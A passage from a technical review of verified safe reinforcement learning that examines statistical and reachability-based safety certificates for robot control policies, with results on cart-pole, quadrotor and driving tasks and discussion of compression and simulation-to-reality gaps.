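For Humanoid, SMC-ES's 10,900 core-hours are 550 to 2,200 times the baselines' GPU hours. A processor core costs much less than a GPU, so this ratio overstates the difference in money, but the difference is still large. With that much compute, a user of PPO-Lagrangian could train many policies, check them all and keep the best one that passed, as long as the checks accounted for the number of policies tried.

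The search probably takes most of the computation. If one training step tries 200 perturbed policies in ten scenarios each, it needs 2,000 simulations, twice as many as a verification test of 1,000 runs, and training takes many steps.

Each doubling of the number of cores saves less time. On the speed-limited HalfCheetah task, training took 4.05 hours with 128 cores, 2.41 with 256, 1.36 with 512 and 1.02 with 1,024. The last doubling cut training time by a quarter but increased core-hours by half. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to communication between machines, because the program sends the network's full weights to every worker. If workers share random seeds, they can generate the perturbations themselves and exchange only the scores. Cao and colleagues adopted this method in their later work.

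### A 1% bound in regular use

A violation probability of 1% per run is high for a machine in regular use. A robot that performs its task 10,000 times could fail 100 times without contradicting its certificate. At exactly 1%, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 0.004%. The true rate may be far lower, possibly zero, but the test can't show that.

The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the bound. At 99% confidence, it takes 4,603 clean runs to show that the violation probability is below 0.1%, and 46,050 to show that it is below 0.01%. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 tasks below 1%, the probability per task must be about one in a million, which takes about 4.6 million clean runs to confirm. Simulation can sometimes supply that many, but beyond some point dangerous cases become too rare for random sampling to find, so the loop produces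 no more counterexamples for training.

The bound also holds only for the distribution of start states and the horizon used in the test. A robot that works all day begins each new run where the last one ended, perhaps in a state that this distribution rarely or never produces. Real failures also tend to occur together. If a worn joint or a wet floor makes the policy unsafe and the simulator doesn't include it, a whole fleet may fail at about the same time, and more simulated runs would not have revealed the problem.

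## Enlarging the verified operating region: Curr-ES on a cart-pole and a quadrotor

An SMC-ES certificate applies to a set of start states the user chooses. If the set is too small, the certificate covers few of the states the machine will encounter. If it is too large, it may include states from which no policy can avoid a violation, such as the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and in that case verification keeps failing. Curr-ES, which Curcio and colleagues published in August 2026, searches for the policy and the set together.

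The outer level of the ideal problem is to find the set Ω of start states with the largest volume. The inner level, which SMC-ES addresses, is to find the policy that never breaks a constraint when started in Ω and has the highest worst-case return. This two-level problem is intractable for general nonlinear robots, so Curr-ES starts from a small region and enlarges it step by step. It trains with the evolution strategy of SMC-ES. Instead of requiring that the policy never break a constraint, it uses the same statistical test as SMC-ES, with ε = δ = 1%, on start states drawn uniformly from Ω.

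### The first ellipsoid

Near its target, a robot behaves almost linearly. Curcio and colleagues write the dynamics as

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + (everything else),

where A and B are known matrices and the last term covers nonlinearities, model errors and disturbances. They then choose a linear controller, a = F s. Without the last term, the state evolves as sₜ₊₁ = (A + BF) sₜ.

The first region is an ellipsoid, Ω = {s : sᵀPs ≤ 1}. The quantity V(s) = sᵀPs works as a squared distance from the target in which some directions count more than others. The matrix P has to satisfy the Lyapunov inequality

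(A + BF)ᵀ P (A + BF) − P ≺ 0,

which means that V decreases at every step from any state except the target itself. A state that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore stays inside and approaches the target.

The inequality is hard to solve directly because F and P are both unknown and multiply each other. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard substitution, Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ, which makes the condition linear in Q and R, so ordinary convex optimisation can solve it. A limit of the form |dᵀs| ≤ 1 holds throughout the ellipsoid if dᵀQd ≤ 1, which is also linear in Q. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to √det Q, so the solver can search for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits.

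The resulting region can be much smaller than necessary. In an invented one-dimensional example, let sₜ₊₁ = 1.2sₜ + aₜ with |s| ≤ 2 and |a| ≤ 0.7, and suppose the designer wants the state to at least halve at every step. The linear controller with the smallest gain that achieves this is a = −0.7s. Beyond |s| = 1 it would need an action larger than 0.7, so the certified region runs from −1 to 1. A neural network, unlike a linear controller, can represent a policy that uses a = −0.7s up to |s| = 1 and applies the full action toward zero beyond it. This policy is safe from every state up to the limit. From 2, the state moves to 1.7, 1.34 and 0.91, and then halves at each step.

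The proof for the first ellipsoid also omits the last term of the dynamics, so it applies to the linear model. The real machine may behave differently.

### Stretching one axis at a time

An ellipsoid in n dimensions has n principal axes. Their directions are the eigenvectors of P, and the half-length of each axis is 1/√eᵢ, where eᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Curr-ES enlarges the region as follows:

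1. Train a policy on the first ellipsoid until it passes verification.
2. Lengthen one axis by an amount that depends on a fixed step size and the room left for expansion.
3. Retrain the policy on the larger region, adding counterexamples to the training scenarios whenever verification fails.
4. If a policy passes, keep it and the larger region, and move on to the next axis. If none passes within the budget, return to the last verified policy and region, and lock that axis.
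5. Stop when every axis is locked.

The search is greedy and never retries a locked axis, although a policy from a later stage might have handled the extension along it. A failed attempt also doesn't mean that the larger region is unsafe, since the optimiser may have run out of time. Smaller steps make such premature locking less likely but require more rounds of training. Each round also adds verification attempts, so the correction for repeated testing matters more here than in a single run of SMC-ES.

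*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) enlarges a small certified ellipsoid differently, by training a backup policy to steer the machine back to it. A second policy does the task, but a filter allows only actions after which the backup could still return the machine safely within a fixed time. This gives a proof instead of a statistical bound, and the backup policy itself needs no certificate. But the method requires known, deterministic dynamics and has to simulate the backup during operation.

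### Results in simulation

Curcio and colleagues tested Curr-ES on two tasks, both with 50 control steps per second. The cart-pole has four state variables. The cart had to stay within 0.35 m of the centre of its track, and the pole had to stay less than 0.8 radians from upright. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, and its policy sets the thrust of each rotor directly. The quadrotor had to fly to a given point and hover there within limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation.

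A second version, Curr-ES-R, trained with random errors of 5% in the sensor readings and of 1% of the permitted range in the actions. The four baselines were plain soft actor-critic (SAC); SAC-Lagrangian; SAC-Lyapunov, which shaped the reward with a Lyapunov function; and SAC-Residual, which learned a correction to the linear controller. All four trained in simulators with randomly varied physical properties.

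The table gives the estimated probability of a violation, followed by the lowest return in brackets. "Standard" refers to the first ellipsoid and "enlarged" to the final one.

| Method | Cart-pole, standard | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, standard | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% (453) | 0% (448) | 0% (448) | 0% (460) |
| Curr-ES-R | 0% (446) | 0% (445) | 0% (477) | 0% (469) |
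| SAC | 13.66% (8) | 20.20% (1) | 8.58% (285) | 18.69% (125) |
| SAC-Lyapunov | 2.57% (11) | 7.20% (10) | 5.26% (15) | 14.95% (20) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.55% (10) | 7.06% (8) | 47.62% (128) | 54.05% (6) |
| SAC-Residual | 4.97% (11) | 8.35% (10) | 14.60% (36) | 40.65% (9) |

The enlarged regions are 6.14 times the size of the certified ones for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. If these figures are ratios of volume, the quantity Curr-ES maximises, most of the difference between them comes from the number of dimensions, which is four for the cart-pole and twelve for the quadrotor. The fourth root of 6.14 and the twelfth root of 224 are both about 1.57, so the average axis grew by about 57% on both machines.

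The zeros mean that the policy passed the statistical test, which for Curr-ES also covered the return. The baselines' returns are only the lowest in the sampled runs, and such minimums are unreliable. For example, SAC-Lyapunov's lowest return was higher on the enlarged quadrotor region than on the standard one, even though the enlarged region contains the standard one.

A bound on the violation probability over a large region also doesn't carry over to a smaller region inside it. The quadrotor's first ellipsoid makes up only 0.45% of the final one, so a policy could fail from every start state in it and still meet the 1% limit overall. For the cart-pole, a violation probability of 1% overall could mean up to 6% in the first ellipsoid. Curcio and colleagues report zero violations on the standard regions, but those results seem to come from policies at a different stage of training than the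 results on the enlarged regions, because Curr-ES's guaranteed return on the quadrotor is higher on the enlarged region. A user whose machine mostly starts near the target should test the final policy there separately.

SAC-Lagrangian's 47.62% failure rate on the quadrotor is probably not typical of constrained learning, because plain SAC, which had no constraints, failed in only 8.58% of runs. The penalty or its settings probably disrupted training. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports much better results with reinforcement learning on six cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. Of its 120 baseline policies, 78 passed a statistical safety test unaided, and 114 passed with a filter that corrects unsafe actions. The start states differ from those in the Curr-ES experiments, so the pass rates are not directly comparable, but they show that policies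 trained with reinforcement learning can pass a statistical safety test on these kinds of systems.

The baselines also used far less computation. They trained on one processor core for about 4 hours on the cart-pole and 10 hours on the quadrotor. Curr-ES took 2.46 and 14.33 hours on up to 1,000 cores, which is up to about 600 and 1,400 times as many core-hours. None of the baselines received counterexamples or a growing set of start states, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage comes from the verifier's feedback.

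### Trials on real machines

Curcio and colleagues then ran Curr-ES, Curr-ES-R and the linear controller on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor, without further training. They left out the four baselines because none had passed verification. The hardware trials therefore compare Curr-ES only with classical control, not with reinforcement learning.

On the cart-pole, each trial lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The table shows how many steps the cart took to settle, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it.

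| Start position | Fan | Linear controller | Curr-ES | Curr-ES-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.20 m | off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.28 m | off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.10 m | on | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | on | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | on | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

Curr-ES-R settled within two seconds in every trial. Plain Curr-ES was usually only a little faster than the linear controller, and in the last row it was much slower and had more than twice the position error. Both versions had enlarged regions, so the training noise probably accounts for most of Curr-ES-R's advantage here. The trials measure performance more than safety, since all three controllers had returns between 963 and 997.

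The quadrotor followed a series of waypoints in an indoor cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 m. In the manufacturer's detailed simulator, the three controllers had performed about equally well. On the real machine, Curr-ES-R flew most smoothly and had the lowest average tracking error, with and without the fan. Curr-ES finished faster but was less accurate. The linear controller was slower, and it failed when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between its linear model and the real quadrotor.

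They also compared policies from the first and last stages of the curriculum. On the cart-pole, the first-stage Curr-ES policy failed to stabilise the pole, while the first-stage Curr-ES-R policy succeeded but was less steady than its final version. In the detailed quadrotor simulator, neither first-stage policy completed the course. All of these policies had passed verification on the first ellipsoid, so a certificate for a small region was a poor predictor of success elsewhere.

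Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to real machines, and propose using its size to judge whether a policy is ready. The evidence is too weak to show that it is essential, because the final policies had also trained for longer and on more counterexamples, which could explain their success equally well. The linear controller, whose certificate covers only the first ellipsoid, also completed the real course when the fan was off.

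### The gap between simulator and machine

The statistical guarantee applies to the simulator, and a more realistic simulator can reveal failures that a simpler one does not. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller from an earlier method. That method designed the controller to tolerate the difference between a simple model and a simulator, but assumed that the simulator always responds in the same way. In 1,000 runs from one start state in a simulator with random variation, the robot collided 44 times.

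One remedy is to measure the gap and include it in the verification. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, apply random actions to the real machine, compare each resulting state with the model's prediction, and record the largest error. They then add random disturbances up to that size to the model and verify the controller on it. The number of measurements follows the same formula as the number of clean runs in SMC-ES. After 459 measurements, there is 99% confidence that at most 1% of new steps will have an error larger than the recorded maximum. This bound applies to single steps, so a run of several hundred steps could still exceed that maximum several times. Curr-ES fixes its noise levels in advance, so its guarantee is not based on measurements of the actual cart-pole or quadrotor.

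### Very small policies

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues used the same curriculum to find out how small a verified policy can be. They tried five network sizes, with 2 to 32 units in each hidden layer. The smallest has 19 trainable parameters on the cart-pole.

The experiments included the evolution strategy, SAC-Lagrangian, and residual versions of both, which add the network's output to that of the linear controller. The table combines the results at 50 and 100 steps per second.

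| Method | Cart-pole policies verified | Quadrotor policies verified |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, residual | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Evolution strategy | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Evolution strategy, residual | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The evolution strategy failed on three quadrotor networks: the two smallest at 50 steps per second and the smallest at 100. Among the quadrotor policies that passed, larger networks tended to have smaller verified regions. Cao and colleagues say this is because a good search direction is harder to estimate when there are more weights to adjust.

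The residual policies flew better in the manufacturer's simulator than the policies without the linear controller, and their verified regions were larger on average. On the real quadrotor, however, the residual policies crashed at both control rates, while the others completed the course. This is evidence against using region size to judge whether a policy is ready for real flight. The simulator's dynamics were closer than the real quadrotor's to the model behind the linear controller, and random noise during training does not correct a systematic error of this kind.

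This study tested a few reinforcement learning policies on hardware, but only on the cart-pole. The one verified SAC-Lagrangian policy was severely unstable, and the residual version kept oscillating. The evolution strategy's policy stabilised the pole at both rates. With so few policies and such small networks, the result is weak evidence of the best performance constrained learning can achieve.

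Cao and colleagues measured the memory use and speed of 40 policies from the two evolutionary methods on a microcontroller with a 128 MHz processor. The programs used 0.5 to 7.5 kB of permanent memory and at most 304 bytes of working memory. Each decision took 10 to 259 microseconds, leaving the processor idle for more than 97% of each control period. The time per decision varied by less than 25 nanoseconds, which is useful because a late control action can be as harmful as a wrong one. The physical cart-pole and quadrotor ran on somewhat more powerful processors.

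### Why compression voids the guarantee

The usual way to get a small network is to train a large one and compress it. Pruning removes units, quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the original. All three produce a different policy from the one that passed verification, so the old test runs don't measure how often the new policy fails.

Even a small change to a policy can push its failure rate over the limit. The braking policy that starts to brake at 39.7 m crashes in 0.5% of starts, within the 1% limit. If compression stores the distance in steps of 3 m, the value becomes 39 m, a change of less than 2%. The car then crashes at any speed above 19.75 m/s, so it crashes in 1.7% of starts, which is over the limit.

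*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) reports such effects in a simulated driving policy. After pruning removed 92% of its parameters, the policy failed all five driving tasks. After distillation with examples from all five, it passed them again. But when the researchers converted the repaired network to 8-bit numbers, it failed both tasks that involved a stop sign, because the car stopped correctly but often never drove on. A version trained with simulated 8-bit rounding drove through the stop line instead. This version was more dangerous, although its actions were closer to those of the original policy.

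Compression did not always hurt performance. The unpruned network passed all five tasks in 8-bit form, and the repaired network passed all five with 16-bit numbers. But each task had only eight test runs, and even with no failures in eight runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 44% at 99% confidence.

Exact proofs have the same limitation. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) notes that networks proven robust in ordinary arithmetic can become vulnerable after quantisation. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), verification methods for standard networks are not sound for quantised ones, and verifying quantised networks is harder.

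A statistical verifier can run the compressed network in the simulator, so repeating the test takes little compute compared with training. If the network fails, the counterexamples can go back into training as before. Cao and colleagues avoid the extra step by training small networks from the start. They also plan to add quantisation to the search, so that the verifier tests each policy at the precision it will have on the machine.

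## Training on the verifier's own bounds: verified safe reinforcement learning

SMC-ES and Curr-ES use a verifier to find failing runs. A reachability verifier also computes how far its bound on the possible states extends into the unsafe region. This distance changes gradually with the policy's weights, so training can use it as a loss and reduce it by gradient descent. If the loss reaches zero for every start state and every step, the policy provably meets a hard constraint over those steps.

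### How bounds pass through a network

The simplest method carries an interval for each quantity through the calculation. For example, a ReLU unit whose input lies between −1 and 2 has an output between 0 and 2. This method is fast, but for the policy that halves the state at every step, it treated the state and action as independent and so reported a spurious violation.

Linear bounds preserve part of that link. They enclose each quantity between two linear functions of the start state. Weighted sums need no approximation. For a ReLU unit whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the bounds are

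αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If the input cannot change sign, the unit is linear and the bounds are exact. Similar lines enclose the sines and products that appear in the equations of motion.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines these pieces. The verifier treats the policy and the dynamics as a single calculation and works backwards from the result. It replaces each ReLU unit with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until the bound depends only on the start state. This takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient. If the bound is too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the start region into smaller pieces and bounds each one, processing tens of thousands in parallel on a graphics processor.

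### One neuron, one step

In an invented example, the dynamics are sₜ₊₁ = 1.5sₜ + aₜ, so the state moves away from zero unless the policy counteracts it. The policy is a single ReLU unit, a = −w · ReLU(s), with w = 0.3. The state can start anywhere from −1 to 2 and must stay between −2.2 and 2.2.

The ReLU unit has the negative coefficient −w in the formula for the next state, so the upper bound uses the lower line. With α = 1, this gives s₁ ≤ 1.5s − ws. This bound is largest at s = 2, where it equals 3 − 2w = 2.4. It exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is −2, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises w to 0.4. The bound falls to 2.2 and the loss to zero, which proves that the policy is safe for one step.

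| Method | Next state, w = 0.3 | Loss | Next state, w = 0.4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | −1.5 to 2.4 | 0.2 | −1.5 to 2.2 | 0 |
| Linear bounds | −1.5 to 2.4 | 0.2 | −1.5 to 2.2 | 0 |
| Intervals | −2.1 to 3 | 0.8 | −2.3 to 3 | 0.9 |

Interval bounds would steer training in the wrong direction here. Their upper limit is 3 for every w, because they combine the largest state with an action of zero. A larger w only widens the range of possible actions, so the interval loss rises as the policy becomes safe. Minimising that loss would not raise w above 0.35, although safety requires 0.4.

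The linear bounds are exact here only because the network is small and α is well chosen. With α = 0, the upper bound would also be 3. A proof that one step is safe also doesn't show that the next step is. From 2, the improved policy moves the state to 2.2 and then to 2.42, which is unsafe.

Marvel, a 2022 method, applied the same principle to programmatic policies, which replace the neural network with a short program that has adjustable constants. It verified the program together with its environment and adjusted the constants to reduce the safety violation in the verifier's over-approximation.

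### A curriculum over the horizon

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) adds a loss on the verifier's bounds to constrained reinforcement learning. Its method, VSRL, searches for the policy with the highest return among those that provably stay safe for the first K steps. The dynamics are a known ReLU network without random disturbances, so K steps of the closed loop form one deep network in which policy and dynamics alternate.

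Training directly on a long horizon would be difficult because the bounds of an untrained policy soon cover most of the state space. VSRL therefore lengthens the horizon one step at a time:

1. Start from a policy trained with an ordinary constrained method, divide the start region into cells, and set k = 1.
2. For each cell, compute a box that contains every state the policy can reach after k steps. Mark the cells whose boxes overlap the unsafe region.
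3. Train on the usual constrained-learning loss plus a bound loss for the marked cells. Recompute the boxes and repeat until no cell is marked or the attempts run out.
4. Store the cells whose boxes come close to the unsafe region, along with the step number, and include them in all later training.
5. Increase k by one and return to step 2, until k reaches K.

The stored cells matter because an update that makes step 20 safe can undo the proof for step 10.

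For an obstacle between positions p and q, and a box from x₁ to x₂, Wu and colleagues give the bound loss

max(x₂ − p, 0) · max(q − x₁, 0).

If the obstacle extends from 3 to 4 and the box from 2.5 to 3.2, the loss is 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.3. Moving the upper end of the box below 3 brings the loss to zero. Raising only the lower end, to 2.8, reduces the loss to 0.24, so training can lower it by shrinking the box as well as by moving the box away from the obstacle.

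VSRL sets the weight on the bound loss in proportion to the ratio of the other loss to the bound loss, up to a maximum. The weight grows as the bound loss shrinks, so the last small overlaps still influence training. In PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, the Lagrange multiplier accumulates past violations.

The marked cells serve as counterexamples, but some may be spurious because a failed proof does not show that the policy is unsafe there. Even spurious counterexamples provide a useful gradient, since the learner can remove the overlap by making the policy either safer or easier to bound, though making it easier to bound may reduce return.

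### Shorter calculations and separate policies

A gradient through k steps of bounds needs memory for the whole chain, which soon exceeds what a graphics processor has. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into stretches. They compute the box at the end of one stretch, use it as the start region for the next, and calculate gradients only through the last stretch. They call this incremental verification. For 20 rounds of training on a single cell, it had the following effect on running time:

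| Problem | Horizon | With incremental verification | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 20 steps | 24.8 s | 185.5 s |
| Vehicle avoidance | 20 steps | 25.5 s | 187.1 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 20 steps | 19.6 s | 152.1 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 8 steps | 49.9 s | 403.6 s |

The saving has two drawbacks. Each new box discards the linear relations between state variables, which can loosen the bounds, although Wu and colleagues argue that training on the earlier steps keeps the boxes tight. The gradient also covers only the last stretch. If that stretch is five steps long, the bound loss cannot train the car to brake 20 steps before the wall. The policy would have to learn this from the ordinary constrained-learning loss, which covers whole runs.

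The curriculum can end with some cells still unproven. VSRL then keeps the policy for the cells where the proof succeeded and groups the rest by the constraint that runs starting there might violate, such as avoiding a particular obstacle. It fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group, verifies the copies, and repeats this for any cells still unproven. In operation, the machine looks up the policy for its start state and uses it for the whole run. The proof remains valid because the verifier has checked each cell's policy for runs that start in that cell.

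Using several policies instead of one raised the share of the start region proven safe to 100% in all four problems that needed them. The gain was small in three of them. A single policy was already proven safe for 99.0% of the start region in vehicle avoidance, 97.6% for the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles and 96.9% with moving ones, but only 74.7% for the 3D quadrotor. Vehicle avoidance needed two policies, and the 2D quadrotor needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones.

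### Five control problems

In lane following, a car must stay near the centre of its lane, within limits on its angle and speed. In vehicle avoidance, a car must reach a goal while avoiding five moving obstacles. The 2D quadrotor moves in a vertical plane with five obstacles, which are fixed in one version and moving in the other. The 3D quadrotor has twelve state variables and four motors, and must avoid five fixed obstacles, one of which represents the ground.

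Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and four other constrained methods: CAP and MBPPO, which also learn a model of the dynamics; CBF-RL, which uses control barrier functions; and RESPO, which estimates which states lead to a violation. The table gives the longest horizon over which the verifier could prove safety for the entire start region, and the average return over full episodes of up to 500 steps.

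| Problem | Proven steps, VSRL | Proven steps, best baseline | Return, VSRL | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 (PPO-PID, MBPPO) | 214 | 326 | 383 (RESPO) |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 | 13 (CAP) | 401 | 303 | 393 (CAP) |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 (RESPO) | 401 | 405 | 411 (PPO-PID) |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 (CAP) | 364 | 371 | 374 (MBPPO) |
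| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 4 (CAP) | 122 | 132 | 145 (PPO-PID) |

The proven horizons overstate VSRL's lead, because a single unproven cell ends a baseline's horizon. In lane following, RESPO has a horizon of only seven steps, yet the verifier proved it safe for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the start region. For the 2D quadrotor with moving obstacles, by contrast, five of the six baselines had no part of the start region proven safe over 50 steps, although more than 99% of their sampled runs were safe. Their failure to pass verification therefore comes mostly from loose bounds, a problem that training on the bounds removed.

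VSRL was also safer in simulation. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million start states for each problem, and none led to a violation within 500 steps. By the formula for clean runs, this puts the violation probability below about one in two million at 99% confidence, far below SMC-ES's 1%. The baselines were nearly as safe in lane following, where each avoided violations in at least 99.9% of runs. But for the 3D quadrotor, even the safest baseline, PPO-PID, failed in nearly 12% of runs.

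In lane following, VSRL's safety came with a much lower return, 44% below RESPO's. Wu and colleagues do not explain the loss. The reward depends on how close the car is to the centre of the lane and to its target speed, so one possible cause is that the policy drives more slowly, which would keep the boxes small. In the other four problems, VSRL's return was between 16% below the best baseline's and 2% above it. All returns are averages over ten episodes, so their reported spread does not measure variation between training runs.

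The horizons are short in real time. The quadrotor simulations use steps of 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. Even the 15-step proof is not trivial, because the 3D quadrotor's lowest start states are 5 cm above the ground obstacle, and with its motors off it would hit the obstacle in about five steps. But the proof ends long before the quadrotor finishes its task, and the evidence for the remaining 485 steps is statistical.

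### Policies that a cheap verifier can check

Verification during training can also make later checks cheaper. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, aim for policies that a fast, approximate verifier can check repeatedly while the machine is running, for example when the specification changes. They use no reward from the environment. At each training step, linear bounds give a box of reachable states for every time step, and the whole loss depends on these boxes. It includes

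- the distance from the centre of each box to the goal,
- the overlap of the boxes with the goal and with the obstacles,
- the volume of the boxes, and
- the change from one box to the next late in the run.

The volume term trains the policy to be easier to verify. In one experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies to drive a simple wheeled vehicle to a goal, one with a weight of 4 on the volume term and the other with a weight of 0.05. Sampled runs of the two were almost identical, but the verifier's bounds were much tighter for the first. Getting similar bounds for the second would require a slower verifier, such as one that splits the start region.

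In another test, the vehicle had to pass two obstacles. A neural policy reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes avoided both obstacles. A simpler policy, whose action was a linear function of the state plus a constant, also avoided the obstacles in the sampled runs, but one of its boxes overlapped an obstacle, so it was harder to verify. It probably could not reduce the spread of states as well as the neural policy could.

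The last term in the list can extend a proof beyond the horizon. With this term, the box after 23 steps lay inside the box after 22, so the vehicle can never leave the earlier box. That box was about 5.5 units long and 1 wide, while the goal region was a square with sides of 1. The vehicle therefore provably stays near the goal, but not necessarily in it.

The volume term may help explain the long shape. Volume is the product of the side lengths, so a box of 0.01 by 10 has the same volume as a square of about 0.32 by 0.32. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making a box very thin in one direction while leaving it long in another.

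Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a policy for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. Its boxes avoided two obstacles on the way to the goal over 20 steps of 0.4 seconds each. This proof therefore covers 8 seconds, much more time than the 50 steps of VSRL's 2D quadrotor. However, the model is easier because the policy sets acceleration in each direction directly, so the quadrotor does not have to tilt to move.

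All these terms are penalties with weights chosen by hand, so training can end with a policy that fails the specification. When this happens, Chaudhury and colleagues suggest using bounds over several steps at once or separate policies for different start regions, as in VSRL.

### Looser bounds over longer horizons

Splitting the start region counteracts the over-approximation that builds up from step to step, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables split. Wu and colleagues mainly split the variables that appear in the safety constraints, such as position and angle. For the 3D quadrotor, the smallest permitted cell size is 0.00625. If this is the width of a cell, splitting the start region only by position gives up to 160 · 32 · 32 = 163,840 cells. Splitting the other nine variables as finely would multiply the count by 16⁹, or about 69 billion.

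Larger networks also make verification harder. He et al. note that the cost of their verifier grows with network size because approximation errors accumulate. The dynamics networks in the VSRL experiments had only two layers of 6 to 16 units.

A more recent tool, DiffReach, is designed to keep the bounds tight by retaining linear relations from one step to the next instead of converting them to boxes. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses it to train policies as well as models of the dynamics. The policies learn to imitate an existing controller while a second loss penalises the total width of the reachable boxes. Like VSRL, the method lengthens the horizon during training. It also begins with more uncertainty about the start state than required and gradually reduces it.

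The resulting policies followed their references almost as well as policies trained without the second loss, and had much tighter bounds. But the bounds still deteriorated over longer horizons. For a quadrotor, Shen and Chou compared the volume of the computed sets with the volume covered by sampled runs:

| Horizon | Volume ratio, no splitting | Volume ratio, start region split into eight |
|---|---|---|
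| Original | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Twice as long | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| Three times | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Four times | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| Five times | 18.62 | 6.24 |

These ratios are medians that exclude every case in which the computed set became infinitely large. That happened in 42% of cases without splitting and 24% with it, so the true deterioration is worse. The ratios with splitting do not rise steadily because the exclusions leave a different set of cases in each row.

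### When the dynamics are themselves a network

VSRL's proofs apply to networks that approximate the equations of motion. Wu and colleagues do not bound the approximation error, so the proofs do not carry over to the original equations, let alone to a physical quadrotor.

A small error per step can matter a great deal. Suppose that the model's prediction is off by at most ε at each step, and that the closed loop multiplies an existing difference by at most L. After K steps, the real state can differ from the predicted one by up to

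ε(Lᴷ − 1)/(L − 1).

For ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this is 0.32 after 15 steps and 11.6 after 50. With L = 0.9, the policy reduces differences, and the error never exceeds 0.1. Training for small reachable sets may therefore also make a policy less sensitive to errors in the model, if the real machine responds in the same way.

A verifier can account for model error by widening the reachable set by ε at every step. The proof then holds for the real machine as long as its dynamics never differ from the model's by more than ε. Measurements on real machines, such as those by Akella and colleagues, can support this assumption but not prove it. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply only to the learned dynamics and suggest adding statistical error bounds of this kind.

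When a system's equations are known, the network that approximates them may be unnecessary. Chaudhury and colleagues compute their bounds directly on the equations of the vehicle and the quadrotor, and α,β-CROWN can now handle sines, products and divisions. This removes the network's approximation error, but the equations still differ from the physical system.

Learned dynamics are still useful where no good equations exist, as when a robot pushes an object across a table. Shen and Chou train such a model with a loss that penalises large reachable sets. If small differences in the start state really lead to large differences later, a model trained to keep its sets small may underestimate those later differences, and the proof would then succeed because the model is wrong. Shen and Chou simulated 64 start states from each start set with the true dynamics, and used the results to estimate how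 much larger the computed sets were than necessary. Comparing volumes does not show whether the real object can leave the computed set.

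## Policies made easy to verify: Trainify and VESPA

VSRL adjusts a network until a verifier can bound it tightly. Trainify and VESPA instead restrict the form of the policy so that the verifier has no network to bound. They divide the state space into regions, Trainify with a grid of cells and VESPA with decision trees, and the policy takes one action throughout each region. Both return counterexamples to the learner. VESPA's experiments also include the same loop without counterexamples, a comparison missing from the work on SMC-ES and Curr-ES.

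### One action per region

Each step of a reachability analysis has two sources of error, the bound on the policy's action and the bound on the dynamics. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, using the verifier POLAR on a system with two state variables. At the fourth step, the error term was ±4.47 for the network and ±0.46 for the dynamics. If every state in a set leads to the same action, the error from bounding the action disappears, because the verifier can run the network on any one state in the set and treat the output as a constant.

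In the earlier one-number example, where states beyond 1.2 in either direction are unsafe, separate bounds on the policy a = −s/2 and the dynamics sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ led to a spurious violation. Suppose the policy instead has four regions:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
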